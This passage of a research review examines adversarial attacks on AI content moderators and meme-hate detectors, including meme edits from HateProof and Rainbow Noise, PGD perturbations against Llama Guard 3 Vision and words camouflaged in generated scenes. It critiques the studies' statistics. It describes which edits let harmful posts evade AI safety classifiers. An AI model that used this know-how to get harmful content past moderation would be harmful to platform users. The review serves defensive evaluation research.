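A successful white-box attack shows that the worst case within the perturbation budget is at least as bad as the measured result, but not how many posts will get past a moderator in practice. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 harmful posts and its moderator misses them at the same rates as the prompts in the Llama Guard 3 Vision test. About 21,000 would pass without tampering. If 1,000 of the posts carried a perturbation made for that moderator, about 490 more would pass. If 50,000 did, about 24,500 more would pass. The attack's success rate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how many posts are altered, which these experiments don't measure.

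Accidental changes would probably add little to that number, since random noise of the same size flipped at most 0.5% of decisions in six of the seven classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested. Perturbations this small are therefore dangerous mainly when someone has searched for them. An altered picture must also still work after any processing on upload. When Shi and colleagues compressed their pictures as JPEGs at quality 75, the attack success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision fell only from 78.4% to 71.2%, so ordinary compression would not have stopped most of these attacks.

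## Experiments on memes with altered captions and pictures

People who post memes can alter the words as well as the picture, so a test of pixel changes alone covers only part of what a moderator may face. *HateProof* (Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues, 2023) used simple editing tools to alter pictures and the words printed on them. *Rainbow Noise* (Tong, Wei and colleagues, 2025) altered captions and pictures separately and then together. Most losses were a few points, far smaller than those from the white-box image attacks, but the two studies disagree about whether moderation systems are more vulnerable to changes in the words or in the picture.

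### Nine edits that need no access to the model

Aggarwal and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows only that a detector uses both words and pixels. They did not search for the most damaging edits, so their changes are closer to random noise than to PGD. The detectors are now several generations old, but the set-up resembles a real platform in that Google's OCR service read the words from each meme's pixels, even when the dataset supplied the text. An edit to the picture could therefore also change the text that the detector received.

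The team used three datasets:

- the Facebook memes that Kiela and colleagues built, with 1,000 in the test set
- HarMeme, a collection of real memes about COVID-19 and US politics, with 354 in the test set
- MAMI, a collection of memes about women with labels for misogyny, with 1,000 in the test set

Two of the three detectors, UNITER and VisualBERT, process words and image regions together from the first layer. The third takes text features from RoBERTa and picture features from ResNet, an image classifier, and joins them only at the end. On unaltered memes, the three detectors' macro-F1 scores averaged 62.5 out of 100 on Facebook's memes, 75.9 on HarMeme and 85.2 on MAMI.

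Three of the nine edits target the words. One adds the word "LOVE" in letters five pixels high, one blurs the text, and one scatters black and white specks over it. Five edits affect the whole picture, and the ninth adds both "LOVE" and specks across all of it. The table gives the loss in macro-F1, averaged over the three detectors. A negative number means the score rose.

| Edit | Facebook | MAMI | HarMeme |
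|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny "LOVE" added | 0.0 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Text blurred | −0.3 | 1.1 | 8.2 |
| Specks over the text | −0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Specks over the picture, light | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Specks over the picture, heavy | 2.9 | 5.0 | 12.3 |
| Newsprint dots | 2.5 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| Pixels swapped, light | 1.6 | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Pixels swapped, heavy | 4.3 | 6.0 | 27.1 |
| "LOVE" and specks together | 2.5 | 9.4 | 5.7 |

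The average loss over the nine edits ranged from 0.8 for UNITER on Facebook's memes to 9.9 for UNITER on HarMeme. The largest single loss was 28.2, when heavy pixel swapping lowered VisualBERT's score on HarMeme from 75.6 to 47.4. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, count 230 harmless and 124 harmful memes in HarMeme's test set. A program that called all of them harmless would score 39, only about 8 points below VisualBERT's score after the pixel swapping.

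The detectors' scores on Facebook's memes had little room to fall because they started close to what random guessing would score, about 50. This can't fully explain the differences between datasets, because the detectors scored highest on MAMI before the memes were altered, yet their scores fell less there than on HarMeme.

Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that some scores rose because the training memes already contained similar flaws, but chance would also explain the increases. With 354 memes, an accuracy near 76% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, more than the 1.5 points that the detectors gained on HarMeme from the added "LOVE". The team also tried "CARESS" and reports the same results as for "LOVE". The OCR program may have missed words that small, in which case adding them did not test the effect of a friendly word. *HateProof* does not report how often the edits changed the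 OCR output.

### What the 10% in the abstract refers to

The abstract of *HateProof* reports a drop "as high as 10%" for certain attacks, but its results include drops of 28%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The 10% figure matches both the highest average drop, 9.94, and the drop for UNITER on HarMeme when the text is blurred, 9.99. Someone who read only the abstract would underestimate the largest drop by almost a factor of three.

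The paper calls its losses percentage differences, which could mean points or shares of the original score. For example, a loss of 28.2 points from 75.6 is a relative loss of 37%. The paper's repair results show which is meant. For each edit, they give the change in score due to the repair and the remaining gap to the original score. Where the paper doesn't set the gap to zero, these two numbers add up to the loss before the repair, apart from an offset that is constant within each dataset.

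On HarMeme, the offset is 1.16 for both blurred text (a loss of 9.99) and heavy pixel swapping (a loss of 27.66). If the losses are in points, a slightly different starting score would produce the same offset in both cases. If they were relative, the second offset would be about 0.93, so the losses are points of macro-F1.

### Two repairs, and their failure on MAMI

The first repair, contrastive learning, trains the detector to give a meme and an altered copy of it similar embeddings. The team altered the pictures with blur, random noise, colour changes, mirroring or conversion to grey, and the words with changes of case, typos or similar-looking characters. The added loss for a meme i and its altered copy j is

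ℓ(i, j) = −log[ exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(s_ik/τ) ],

where s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and k runs over the other items in the training batch, including the copy. The constant τ was 0.5. Suppose the batch contains the copy, with a similarity of 0.9, and one unrelated meme, with a similarity of 0.1. The loss is then 0.18. If the edit lowered the copy's similarity to 0.5, the loss would rise to 0.37, and training would push the two embeddings back together.

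The second repair, a form of adversarial training called VILLA, perturbs the numbers that represent image regions or words, one channel at a time, rather than the pixels or characters. The team also averaged the predictions of the two repaired models. The table shows the average change, in points, in UNITER's macro-F1 on the altered memes.

| Dataset | Contrastive learning | VILLA | Average of both |
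|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.1 | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| HarMeme | −1.4 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| MAMI | −7.8 | −3.2 | −2.3 |

The improvement on Facebook's memes is larger than the loss it was meant to undo, since the nine edits had lowered UNITER's score by only 0.8 points on average. Adding "LOVE" had lowered the score by 0.1 points, yet the combined repair raised the score on those memes by 6.4. The repair evidently made UNITER better at classifying Facebook's memes in general, which is useful but different from making it resistant to edits. *HateProof* reports the repaired models' scores only on altered memes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

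On HarMeme, where the edits lowered scores the most, the combined repair recovered less than a tenth of the average loss. It regained 5.1 points under heavy pixel swapping, but the score was still 23.7 points below the original. For the newsprint pattern, it lowered scores further on both Facebook's memes and HarMeme.

All three repairs lowered the average score on MAMI. With contrastive learning, UNITER's score on newsprint memes was 17.3 points below its original score, compared with 6.8 points below without any repair. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of MAMI's images, citing an average bit depth of 4.30, against 9.54 for Facebook's memes and 43.90 for HarMeme. Ordinary colour files use 24 bits per pixel, so 43.90 can't be bit depth in the usual sense, and it is unclear what the numbers measure. Low quality may still be the cause, but Aggarwal and colleagues don't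 test this, for example by reducing the quality of HarMeme's images and repeating the training.

The team describes all nine edits as new to the repaired models, but this overstates how new they were, since the contrastive training included blurred and noisy pictures. The training also included similar-looking characters, but none of the nine test edits used them, so the results don't show whether that part of the training helped.

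### Rainbow Noise and its separate edits

Tong and colleagues used PrideMM, a collection of 5,063 memes related to the LGBTQ+ movement, and list 1,003 of them as test memes. They tested two small detectors trained on PrideMM, MemeCLIP and MemeBLIP2, which add a few trainable layers to the pre-trained image-and-text models CLIP and BLIP-2. They also tested GPT-4.1, a general VLM from OpenAI, without training it on PrideMM. None of the models was trained on altered memes.

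The dataset supplies each caption as characters, and the team edited those characters directly. The four caption edits were:

- typos, a mixture of real and artificial spelling mistakes
- HotFlip, which uses a model's gradients to choose character changes that raise its loss
- universal triggers, which add a short fixed string, chosen to push a classifier towards one label
- back-translation, which translates the caption into another language and back to produce a paraphrase

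The team altered the pictures with a universal perturbation (one fixed pattern of pixel changes designed to work on many images), a standard set of 15 common corruptions such as blur and noise, and AugMix, which layers several simple image changes. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Edit | MemeCLIP | MemeBLIP2 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| HotFlip | 3.5 | 4.4 | −1.0 |
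| Universal triggers | 1.8 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Back-translation | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| Universal perturbation | −0.9 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Common corruptions | 2.0 | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| AugMix | 0.1 | 1.7 | −1.0 |

The caption edits lowered the two detectors' scores by up to about 5 points, while the picture edits lowered them by at most 2. GPT-4.1's score barely changed, although it was slightly less accurate than MemeCLIP on unaltered memes (73.8% against 74.4%).

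GPT-4.1 had two advantages in this test. Outsiders can't compute its gradients, so the team must have used another model to choose the HotFlip edits, and such edits often transfer poorly. PrideMM's memes also have their words printed on the picture, and Tong and colleagues don't mention removing them. If GPT-4.1 could read those words, altering the caption would have little effect. An attacker who altered the printed words instead might get a different result.

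Tong and colleagues interpret the small gains under noise as a sign that distortion helps GPT-4.1 focus on relevant content. A one-point gain is too small to support that, because it could come from ordinary variation between runs. The paper reports no repeated run on unaltered memes.

The HotFlip results also call for some caution because an altered caption may lose its meaning. In the paper's example, random letters replace several of the main words in a sentence supporting equal rights, leaving a string of fragments. Some errors on such captions therefore don't count as flips. The paper's back-translation example stays much closer to the original.

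*Rainbow Noise* doesn't test look-alike characters separately either. Its introduction mentions them as a common way to hide hate, but the typos in its example only rearrange ordinary letters. Neither study therefore shows how a Cyrillic letter in the caption would affect a meme detector that also processes the picture.

### How much the differences of a few points mean

With 1,003 test memes, an accuracy of 74% has a standard error of 1.4 points. But the test may have used only 507 memes, which would raise the standard error to 1.9 points. Nearly every accuracy in *Rainbow Noise* corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 507, and Mei and colleagues count 507 memes in PrideMM's test set, 260 harmless and 247 hateful.

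Because both accuracies were measured on the same memes, comparing them is more precise than these numbers suggest. How much more precise depends on how many decisions changed, but Tong and colleagues report only the totals. MemeBLIP2's loss of 4.9 points is about 25 memes out of 507. If back-translation made 35 correct answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, the loss would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If it made 100 correct answers wrong and 75 wrong answers right, the evidence for a real loss would be borderline.

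The totals can also completely hide flipped judgments. MemeCLIP is called "entirely immune" to back-translation because its accuracy stayed the same, but accuracy would also stay the same if new errors and new correct answers were equal in number. Neither study reports the miss rate and false-positive rate separately, so it is unclear whether the edits mainly let hateful memes through or got harmless ones blocked.

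MemeBLIP2's accuracy on unaltered memes is also uncertain, since it is 76.8% in the results for caption edits but 75.7% in the results for picture edits. With the lower figure, its losses from caption edits are 1.6 to 3.8 points instead of 2.7 to 4.9. They are still mostly larger than the losses from picture edits, but the gap is much narrower. The 1.1-point difference between the two accuracy figures is more than half of the largest loss from any picture edit.

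The team miscalculated absolute robustness, one of the paper's measures, which makes every result look nearly perfect. The measure is supposed to be 1 minus the loss in percentage points divided by 100, so a loss of 4.4 points should give 0.956. The team entered the accuracies as fractions but still divided by 100, which gives 0.99956. The error does not affect the accuracies themselves.

### Altering the caption and the picture together

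Combining four caption edits with three picture edits gives twelve pairs. Across these pairs, MemeCLIP lost an average of 2.9 points of accuracy and MemeBLIP2 lost 3.7. Neither loss is much larger than the loss from a single caption edit, so editing the picture as well usually made little difference.

Back-translation is the exception for MemeCLIP. The table shows how many points of accuracy are lost with each picture edit, alone and combined with back-translation.

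| Picture edit | MemeCLIP, picture edit alone | MemeCLIP, with back-translation | MemeBLIP2, picture edit alone | MemeBLIP2, with back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0 | – | 4.9 |
| Universal perturbation | −0.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Common corruptions | 2.0 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| AugMix | 0.1 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Common corruptions combined with back-translation lower MemeCLIP's score by 8 points, whereas their separate effects add up to 2. This could be a real interaction, since a detector that can't interpret a paraphrased caption may rely more on the picture, and damage to the picture would then matter more than usual.

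MemeBLIP2 doesn't fit that explanation. It lost only 3.8 points with back-translation alone, but it did better with back-translation plus a picture edit. MemeCLIP's loss of 4.5 points is also odd, because the team had paired a harmless paraphrase with a harmless pixel pattern. The back-translated captions may have differed between the two sets of runs, which would affect all three pairs. An interaction this large needs a second test before anyone relies on it.

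*HateProof* tests only one combined edit, specks plus one tiny added word, and does not say whether the specks were light or heavy. If they were light, the combination caused a greater loss than the sum of the separate losses for every detector on every dataset. If they were heavy, the combination did less damage than the specks alone on HarMeme, by 7 points on average. Light specks are more plausible, since adding one tiny word should hardly cancel the effect of heavy noise. In that case, the detector built from RoBERTa and ResNet lost 16.5 points on MAMI under the combination, compared with 6.2 for the two separate losses added together.

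### An adapter that reduces the loss but also the accuracy

Tong and colleagues tried to make MemeBLIP2 more stable with a Text Denoising Adapter, a small trainable module that corrects the text embedding x before the detector combines it with the picture. It first computes a gate between 0 and 1,

g = sigmoid(W_g x + b_g),

and then returns

y = x + s · g · MLP(LayerNorm(x)).

The MLP is a small neural network that proposes a correction, LayerNorm rescales the MLP's input, and s is a learned number that scales the correction. During training, dropout sets random parts of the correction to zero. When the gate g is near 0, the embedding passes through almost unchanged. The gate is meant to stay closed for a clear caption and open for a damaged one.

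The adapter reduced the average accuracy loss over the twelve pairs from 3.7 points to 2.0, and Tong and colleagues call the result the most robust of their models. But it also lowered accuracy on unaltered memes from 75.7% to 73.0%, so the smaller losses are measured from a lower baseline. Average accuracy over the pairs was 70.9% with the adapter and 72.0% without it, and the adapter improved accuracy in only three of the twelve. On these figures, an operator who cares about correct decisions would leave the adapter out.

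The adapter may have performed poorly because the team used no altered memes in training. It therefore had no pairs of damaged and original captions from which to learn which features of an embedding are noise. The team has released 10,000 altered samples for future training, which would test the idea more fairly.

### Whether the words or the picture are weaker

*HateProof* concludes that image edits are always more severe than text edits. On HarMeme, the five edits to the whole picture lowered scores by an average of 12.9 points, and the three edits to the words lowered them by 2.6. *Rainbow Noise* reaches the opposite conclusion and advises developers to make the text encoder more robust or improve the picture channel enough to compensate.

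Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as an image edit. In *HateProof*, specks and swapped pixels cover the printed words as well as the picture, so they can damage the OCR transcript. Blurring the text alone lowered the HarMeme detectors' scores by 8.2 points, which shows how much they depended on a readable transcript. A loss that *HateProof* attributes to the picture might therefore come from damage to the text. *Rainbow Noise* supplies the caption as a text string, so picture edits cannot change it.

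OCR errors probably don't explain the whole drop in performance. Specks over the text alone lowered performance on HarMeme by 1.1 points, while specks over the whole picture lowered it by 4.4 or 12.3. If the specks were equally dense in both tests, most of the larger drop must have come from changes to the picture itself, but the paper doesn't give the densities. Running the detectors on altered pictures with the original transcripts would separate the effect of OCR errors from the effect of the altered picture.

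There is also no common scale for comparing the strength of text edits, such as swapped letters, with that of image edits, such as blur. The typos in *Rainbow Noise* scramble most of the longer words in the example caption, while heavy pixel swapping in *HateProof* shifts the whole picture. Either study could have reversed its ranking by making one kind of edit stronger. A fair comparison might adjust the edits until people find the altered words and pictures equally hard to understand.

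The image encoders also differ. UNITER and VisualBERT receive features of 36 image regions from an object detector, and swapping pixels may change which objects it finds. MemeCLIP uses CLIP's encoder. Tong and colleagues attribute MemeCLIP's greater stability partly to CLIP's training on noisy web data and partly to a "trainable vision stack", but they also describe MemeCLIP as keeping CLIP frozen, which would contradict the second explanation.

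Their strongest evidence for the importance of text comes from switching off either the caption or the picture. MemeCLIP's accuracy was 74.3% with both, 58.9% with only the caption and 48.5% with only the picture. The last figure is below the 51.3% that a program would get by calling every meme harmless. MemeCLIP therefore breaks down without the caption, but because it was trained on both, this result is weak evidence of how well a classifier trained only on pictures would do.

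On other memes, the picture is very informative. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025) reports 80.25% accuracy for an image-only model on the MemeMind dataset, and finds that text alone is often insufficient. A VLM fine-tuned on the same data, with access to both image and text, reached 83.93%, less than four points higher. Which channel is weaker therefore depends on the memes as well as the detector, and neither study supports a general rule.

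When OCR fails completely, a detector may receive no text. *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning* (2026) studies this case and proposes a detector that maps the picture and the words separately into a shared representation, so it can still work without the words. Missing text is a different problem from misleading text, and *Rainbow Noise* still seems to be the most recent study to combine caption edits with picture edits on memes.

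### Detectors that look up similar memes

Two detectors from 2025 compare each new meme with stored, labelled ones. Their developers tested them with the heavy specks from *HateProof*, without altering the captions. The specks are random, so these tests measure resistance to noise, although both papers call the tests adversarial.

Mei and colleagues use a VLM to turn each meme into an embedding and find the 20 most similar memes in the store. They add up these neighbours' similarities to the new meme, counting those of harmless neighbours as negative, and a sigmoid turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. For example, with two hateful neighbours at similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 and a harmless one at 0.7, the sum is 1.0 and the score is 0.73. The system also has an ordinary classifier that uses the same embedding without looking up neighbours.

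The published version, *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025), claims in its abstract that its system is more robust than ordinary fine-tuning, but the detailed results on Facebook's memes are mixed. With the specks added, accuracy fell by 6.3 points for an ordinarily fine-tuned VLM, 6.6 for the new system's classifier and 5.2 for the new system's vote. With 1,000 test memes, a difference of about one point between systems could easily be chance.

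The loss fell to 3.4 points when Mei and colleagues added noisy memes to the store. This is practical because an operator can add examples without retraining the model. But the operator has to know which kind of noise to add, so the result applies to an edit that people have already seen.

*Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses stored explanations instead of voting. For each labelled meme, GPT-4o writes a short note on why a model might misjudge it, for example by missing an ironic contrast between the words and the picture. To judge a new meme, the system retrieves the notes for the two most relevant labelled memes and adds them to the prompt of a vision-language model, which decides whether the new meme is harmful.

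On 2,000 of Facebook's memes, the specks lowered the accuracy of InternVL3-14B, an open VLM, from 68.25% to 67.75%. When the model also had the notes, the specks lowered its accuracy from 76.95% to 75.54%. The notes therefore made the system slightly more sensitive to noise, but it was still almost 8 points more accurate than the VLM alone. Wang and colleagues think the system is more sensitive because it uses fine visual details to find relevant memes.

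The same type of noise thus lowered the fine-tuned VLM's score by 6.3 points and the prompted one's by only 0.5. GPT-4.1, which also had no special training on memes, was similarly stable in *Rainbow Noise*. Fine-tuning may teach a detector to use small visual details that noise destroys. The two teams could also have applied different amounts of noise, and a detector that starts at 68% has less room to drop. Testing one VLM on the same noisy files before and after fine-tuning would show which explanation is right.

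## What people see in the altered content

When a moderation system changes its decision on an altered post, the change is a mistake only if the post still means the same thing to readers. HateBench's annotators found that some edited posts no longer meant the same thing.

Researchers have asked people whether they notice an edit and whether they can still recognise the content. They have asked much less often whether people still find the content harmful, and only that answer determines whether a changed decision is a flip.

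### Words hidden in a scene

In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared people with VLMs on CamHarmTI, a benchmark of more than 4,500 posts. For each post, they removed one keyword from a harmful sentence, hid it in the scene of a generated picture and printed the rest of the sentence at the top or bottom. They then added a caption that is harmless by itself. On the forum that bans parrots, such a post might show the words "come and meet my" above a garden whose branches form the word "parrot".

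In a third of the posts, objects such as seashells spell the word. In another third, the "compositional" posts, parts of the scene form letters only when the viewer looks at the whole picture. In the rest, the software darkens the picture along the letters, by up to half at the letters' centres.

Li and colleagues showed six posts, two of each kind, to 114 people without mentioning hidden words and asked whether each post was harmful. Four other people, who knew about the hidden words, each searched 300 posts for them. Twelve VLMs transcribed the text in each picture and judged the post. As a control, the VLMs also received the complete sentence in black letters on a white background.

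For each kind of post, the table shows, as percentages, how often the model or group read the hidden word and how often it judged the post harmful.

| | Plain text | Objects | Compositional | Darkened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 / 73 | 91 / 69 | 0.3 / 0.5 | 7 / 10 |
| Grok 4 | 98 / 93 | 89 / 81 | 1.0 / 6 | 9 / 16 |
| Qwen2.5VL-72B | 100 / 98 | 74 / 78 | 0.6 / 11 | 4 / 16 |
| LLaVA1.5-13B | 77 / 68 | 70 / 58 | 0.4 / 39 | 8 / 44 |
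| Informed people | – | 97 / – | 96 / – | 98 / – |
| Uninformed people | – | – / 68–70 | – / 64–71 | – / 68–89 |

The best of the 12 models, LLaVA1.5-7B, read only 2.1% of the compositional words, a figure the abstract wrongly attributes to GPT-4o. GPT-4o read 0.3%, which is consistent with one success in 384 pictures. When objects spelled the word, GPT-4o came within seven points of the informed people, so the gap between GPT-4o and people depends heavily on how the picture hides the word.

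### How fair the comparison is

The two groups had different tasks. The informed group's results show that people can read the words when they search for them. The uninformed group is closer to ordinary users, but Li and colleagues mention no harmless posts among the six. If there were none, a participant who called every post harmful would have scored 100%. LLaVA1.5-13B judged 39% of the compositional posts harmful after reading almost none of the hidden words, so it must have been reacting to something else, and some participants may have done the same.

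The uninformed group's results also rest on only two posts of each kind. Participants did better on phones than on desktop computers, which Li and colleagues attribute to screen size and pixel density, but only 17 people used a desktop. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of answers if everyone judged all six posts, so some answers may be missing. People were not tested on a plain-text control, so it is unclear whether those who called a post harmless missed the word or read it and didn't think the post was harmful.

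In the control, GPT-4o read every plain sentence but judged only 73% of the posts harmful. Li and colleagues had kept only posts whose full wording GPT-4o had already called a violation in a text-only check, so some of its errors have nothing to do with camouflage.

Two other choices put the models at a disadvantage. The prompt told them to treat incomplete phrases as neutral and not to imagine missing words, so a model that missed the keyword was following instructions when it passed the post. People received only general guidelines. The team also selected pictures partly by comparing OCR results on the full-size picture and a shrunken copy, then checked by eye that the words were legible. This probably favoured pictures that people can read but software misreads.

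But these differences can hardly explain a gap between 2% and 96%, and a second study makes the instructions a less likely cause. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) hid hateful words and symbols in 1,860 generated scenes and tested nine VLMs. When one prompt guided the VLMs step by step to ignore fine details and look for the main pattern, the best VLM flagged about 10% of the pictures with hidden words, and GPT-4o flagged fewer than 1%. GPT-4o flagged all of the same messages when they weren't hidden. In a separate test with hidden digits, every VLM identified fewer than 10%.

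In the same study, three members of the research team, who knew the list of possible messages, saw the message at once in 1,031 pictures. They found it in another 540 only after blurring the picture or zooming out. Someone scrolling past would probably miss many of the messages in those 540.

Both tests predate the VLMs of 2026. The newer systems in CamHarmTI, such as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better on compositional words than much older ones, but this is weak evidence of how their successors would perform.

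### A failure to perceive, which training can reduce

Hidden words work differently from PGD, which searches for pixel changes that lower a moderator's score. The letters are large, but the models miss them because their image encoders respond mainly to the details of the scene, so removing detail helps. When Qu and colleagues blurred their pictures and then increased the contrast, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3% to 70%. That result covers only hateful pictures, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones GPT-4o would flag after the same treatment.

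Training also improved recognition. Li and colleagues trained only the image encoders of two small VLMs, using 500 pictures of each kind. Qwen2.5VL-7B then read 89.3% of the compositional words, up from 0.5%, and LLaVA1.5-7B read 68.1%, up from 2.1%. The average gain over both models and all three kinds was 55.94 points. The abstract reports that average as Qwen's gain, but Qwen gained 62.6 points.

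The percentages after training are consistent with test sets of only about 90 pictures of each kind, but gains this large can't be chance. They show that the pictures contain enough information for a VLM to read the words. The training and test pictures came from the same generators, so the tests don't measure how well the trained models would handle a new way of hiding words. Qwen also judged 88% of the compositional posts harmful, up from 31%, but the test included no harmless posts, so it can't show how much of that increase is better judgment.

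Adding three solved examples to the prompt made almost no difference. For two of the three models tested, every result was the same to two decimal places with and without the examples, which looks more like a reporting error than a real finding.

### How legible altered words are

Visible substitutions need to be tested for legibility, unlike perfect look-alikes. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, 150 crowd workers saw pairs of altered versions of the same word, without the original. For each pair, they chose the more legible version or answered that both or neither were legible. In the first round, the software replaced about half of each word's letters on average, far more than the single letter replaced in "parrot".

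All three annotators gave the same answer for 49% of the test pairs, and at least two agreed for 93%. Disagreement is probably rarer for everyday substitutions, because later rounds deliberately focused on borderline cases.

The number of changed letters was a poor guide to legibility. A simple statistical model based only on the share of letters replaced and how distant the substitutes were from the originals matched the researchers' judgments 56.7% of the time. Researchers therefore can't assume that text is legible because few characters were changed, or unreadable because many were.

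The workers judged whether a word was legible but never typed what they thought it said, so some may have confidently read the wrong word. They also saw each word without a surrounding sentence to help them recognise it.

*AIRRI* (2026), which presents text designed so that people but not machines can read it, includes the opinions of four specialists in typography, design and cognitive psychology. They stressed keeping the letters' structure, making lines easy to follow and leaving enough contrast with the background. Their advice is sensible, but it is not a measurement of how well people read the text.

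### Whether people notice changed pixels

The common budget of 8/255 is near the limit of what people notice. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and perturbed pictures on a scale from 1 (no visible difference) to 3 (visible and annoying). Average ratings stayed below 2 for budgets up to 8/255 and exceeded 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers picked out the perturbed version of a face photograph 60.8% of the time at 8/255, compared with 50% for guessing.

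*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that people labelled 27.4% of perturbed pictures as perturbed at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. Those rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many clean pictures people labelled as perturbed, because a participant who called every picture clean would score 0%.

A second test in the same paper found that attacks with the same budget can differ widely in how visible they are. Ten people saw pictures from four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255, and selected the half that looked most perturbed. They chose 84% of the pictures from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. Attacks with no pixel limit can be even more obvious. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings and found that people easily distinguish these attacks' pictures from authentic ones, despite earlier claims that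 nobody could see the changes.

People can notice an edit and still understand the picture. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs covered by a clearly visible geometric pattern and stayed above 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty. They had only ten categories to choose from, which makes the task easier than interpreting a meme. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), people correctly identified 95% of altered handwritten digits.

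### Whether the same changes also sway people

Ilyas and colleagues argue that an adversarial perturbation contains faint evidence for the wrong label. If so, people might respond to it too, and they do, slightly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed 389 people two nearly identical versions of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different wrong category. Participants had unlimited time to choose, for example, which version looked more like a cat, although neither showed one.

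In a forced choice with a perturbation budget of only 2/255, people chose the version perturbed towards the category named in the question, such as "cat", 52% of the time. A neural network not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. The effect in people was small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it grew with the budget. The forced choice was needed to reveal it, since people made few errors when classifying single perturbed pictures, even at 16/255.

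*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) had already found that short viewing times make people more vulnerable. When Veerabadran and colleagues briefly showed pictures altered with a budget of 32/255, participants made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than with the same pattern turned upside down. That budget is four times the common one, and the pattern may simply have covered important details.

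Two other studies disagree about whether people can anticipate a machine's mistakes. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports reliable agreement between people and machines on pictures ranging from television static to photographs. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* finds that this agreement drops to near chance after controlling for the choice of pictures, the answer options and the attack method. The second result seems more convincing because it explains how the first could have arisen. With only a few labels to choose from, people can guess from a colour or texture.

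Training a model to resist small perturbations doesn't make it judge pictures as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, but the average had to be about 50% because each choice matched one classifier in the pair and not the other. A better comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no role in creating the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A moderation model with high robust accuracy could therefore give stable labels that its users would reject.

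### The smallest change that a model notices

In research on human vision, a just-noticeable difference is the smallest change a person can perceive. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to VLMs in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, defining it as the smallest difference between inputs that a model detects. They built a dataset with about 489,000 altered versions of 21,598 pictures to measure it.

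A pilot test changed the contrast of 50 pictures in small steps and measured how often 16 open VLMs reported the change. Starting from level 40, people noticed a difference at about level 41.4. Between levels 40 and 50, nine of the 16 models reported a change in at most 1.2% of their answers. Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported one in 89%, but it also did so in 75% between levels 0 and 5, where people saw no difference, so it probably reports differences whether or not it detects them.

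This threshold measures what a model can report and doesn't show which changes would alter its verdict on harm. The signal-to-noise ratios given by Chen and colleagues suggest that the contrast changes between levels 40 and 50 typically moved pixel values by 1.5 to 10 storage steps. A PGD attack that could move each pixel value by at most 8 of these steps reversed most of Llama Guard 3 Vision's correct decisions on harmful prompts. A VLM can therefore miss a change that people see easily, yet reverse its answer when an attacker chooses the direction of a similarly sized change. Measuring the smallest change that flips a harm label would require finding the lowest limit at which an attack succeeds on each post.

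### Which edits are known to preserve meaning

| Edit | Evidence from people | Does the harmful meaning survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect look-alikes and invisible characters | None needed if the displayed text is identical | Yes |
| A few changed letters or words | Harm judgments on small samples in HateBench | Usually |
| Many substituted letters | Legibility ratings of single words | Depends on the word |
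| Pixel changes up to 8/255 | Tests of noticing and naming | Very likely, but inferred |
| Blur, specks or patterns over a meme | Naming of masked photographs by six people | Mostly assumed |
| Words hidden in a scene | Searches by informed readers; harm judgments without harmless controls | Yes for readers who find the word |

The inference about small pixel changes is strong. If people still recognise a skunk and can read the words printed across it, they have little reason to understand the joke differently. The inference is weaker for blur or heavy specks, which can remove the insult by making a short word illegible. An inexpensive direct test would show one group the original memes and another group the altered ones, mix in harmless memes, and ask both groups the question that the moderator has to answer.

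## What is known about moderation systems in use

People outside laboratories alter the spelling of harmful posts. *Perturbations in the Wild* trained a classifier on spellings from real toxic posts. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, call deliberate misspelling a common way to get past toxicity classifiers. They are well placed to know, because they work at Google Research and at Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, but they give no figure for how common it is.

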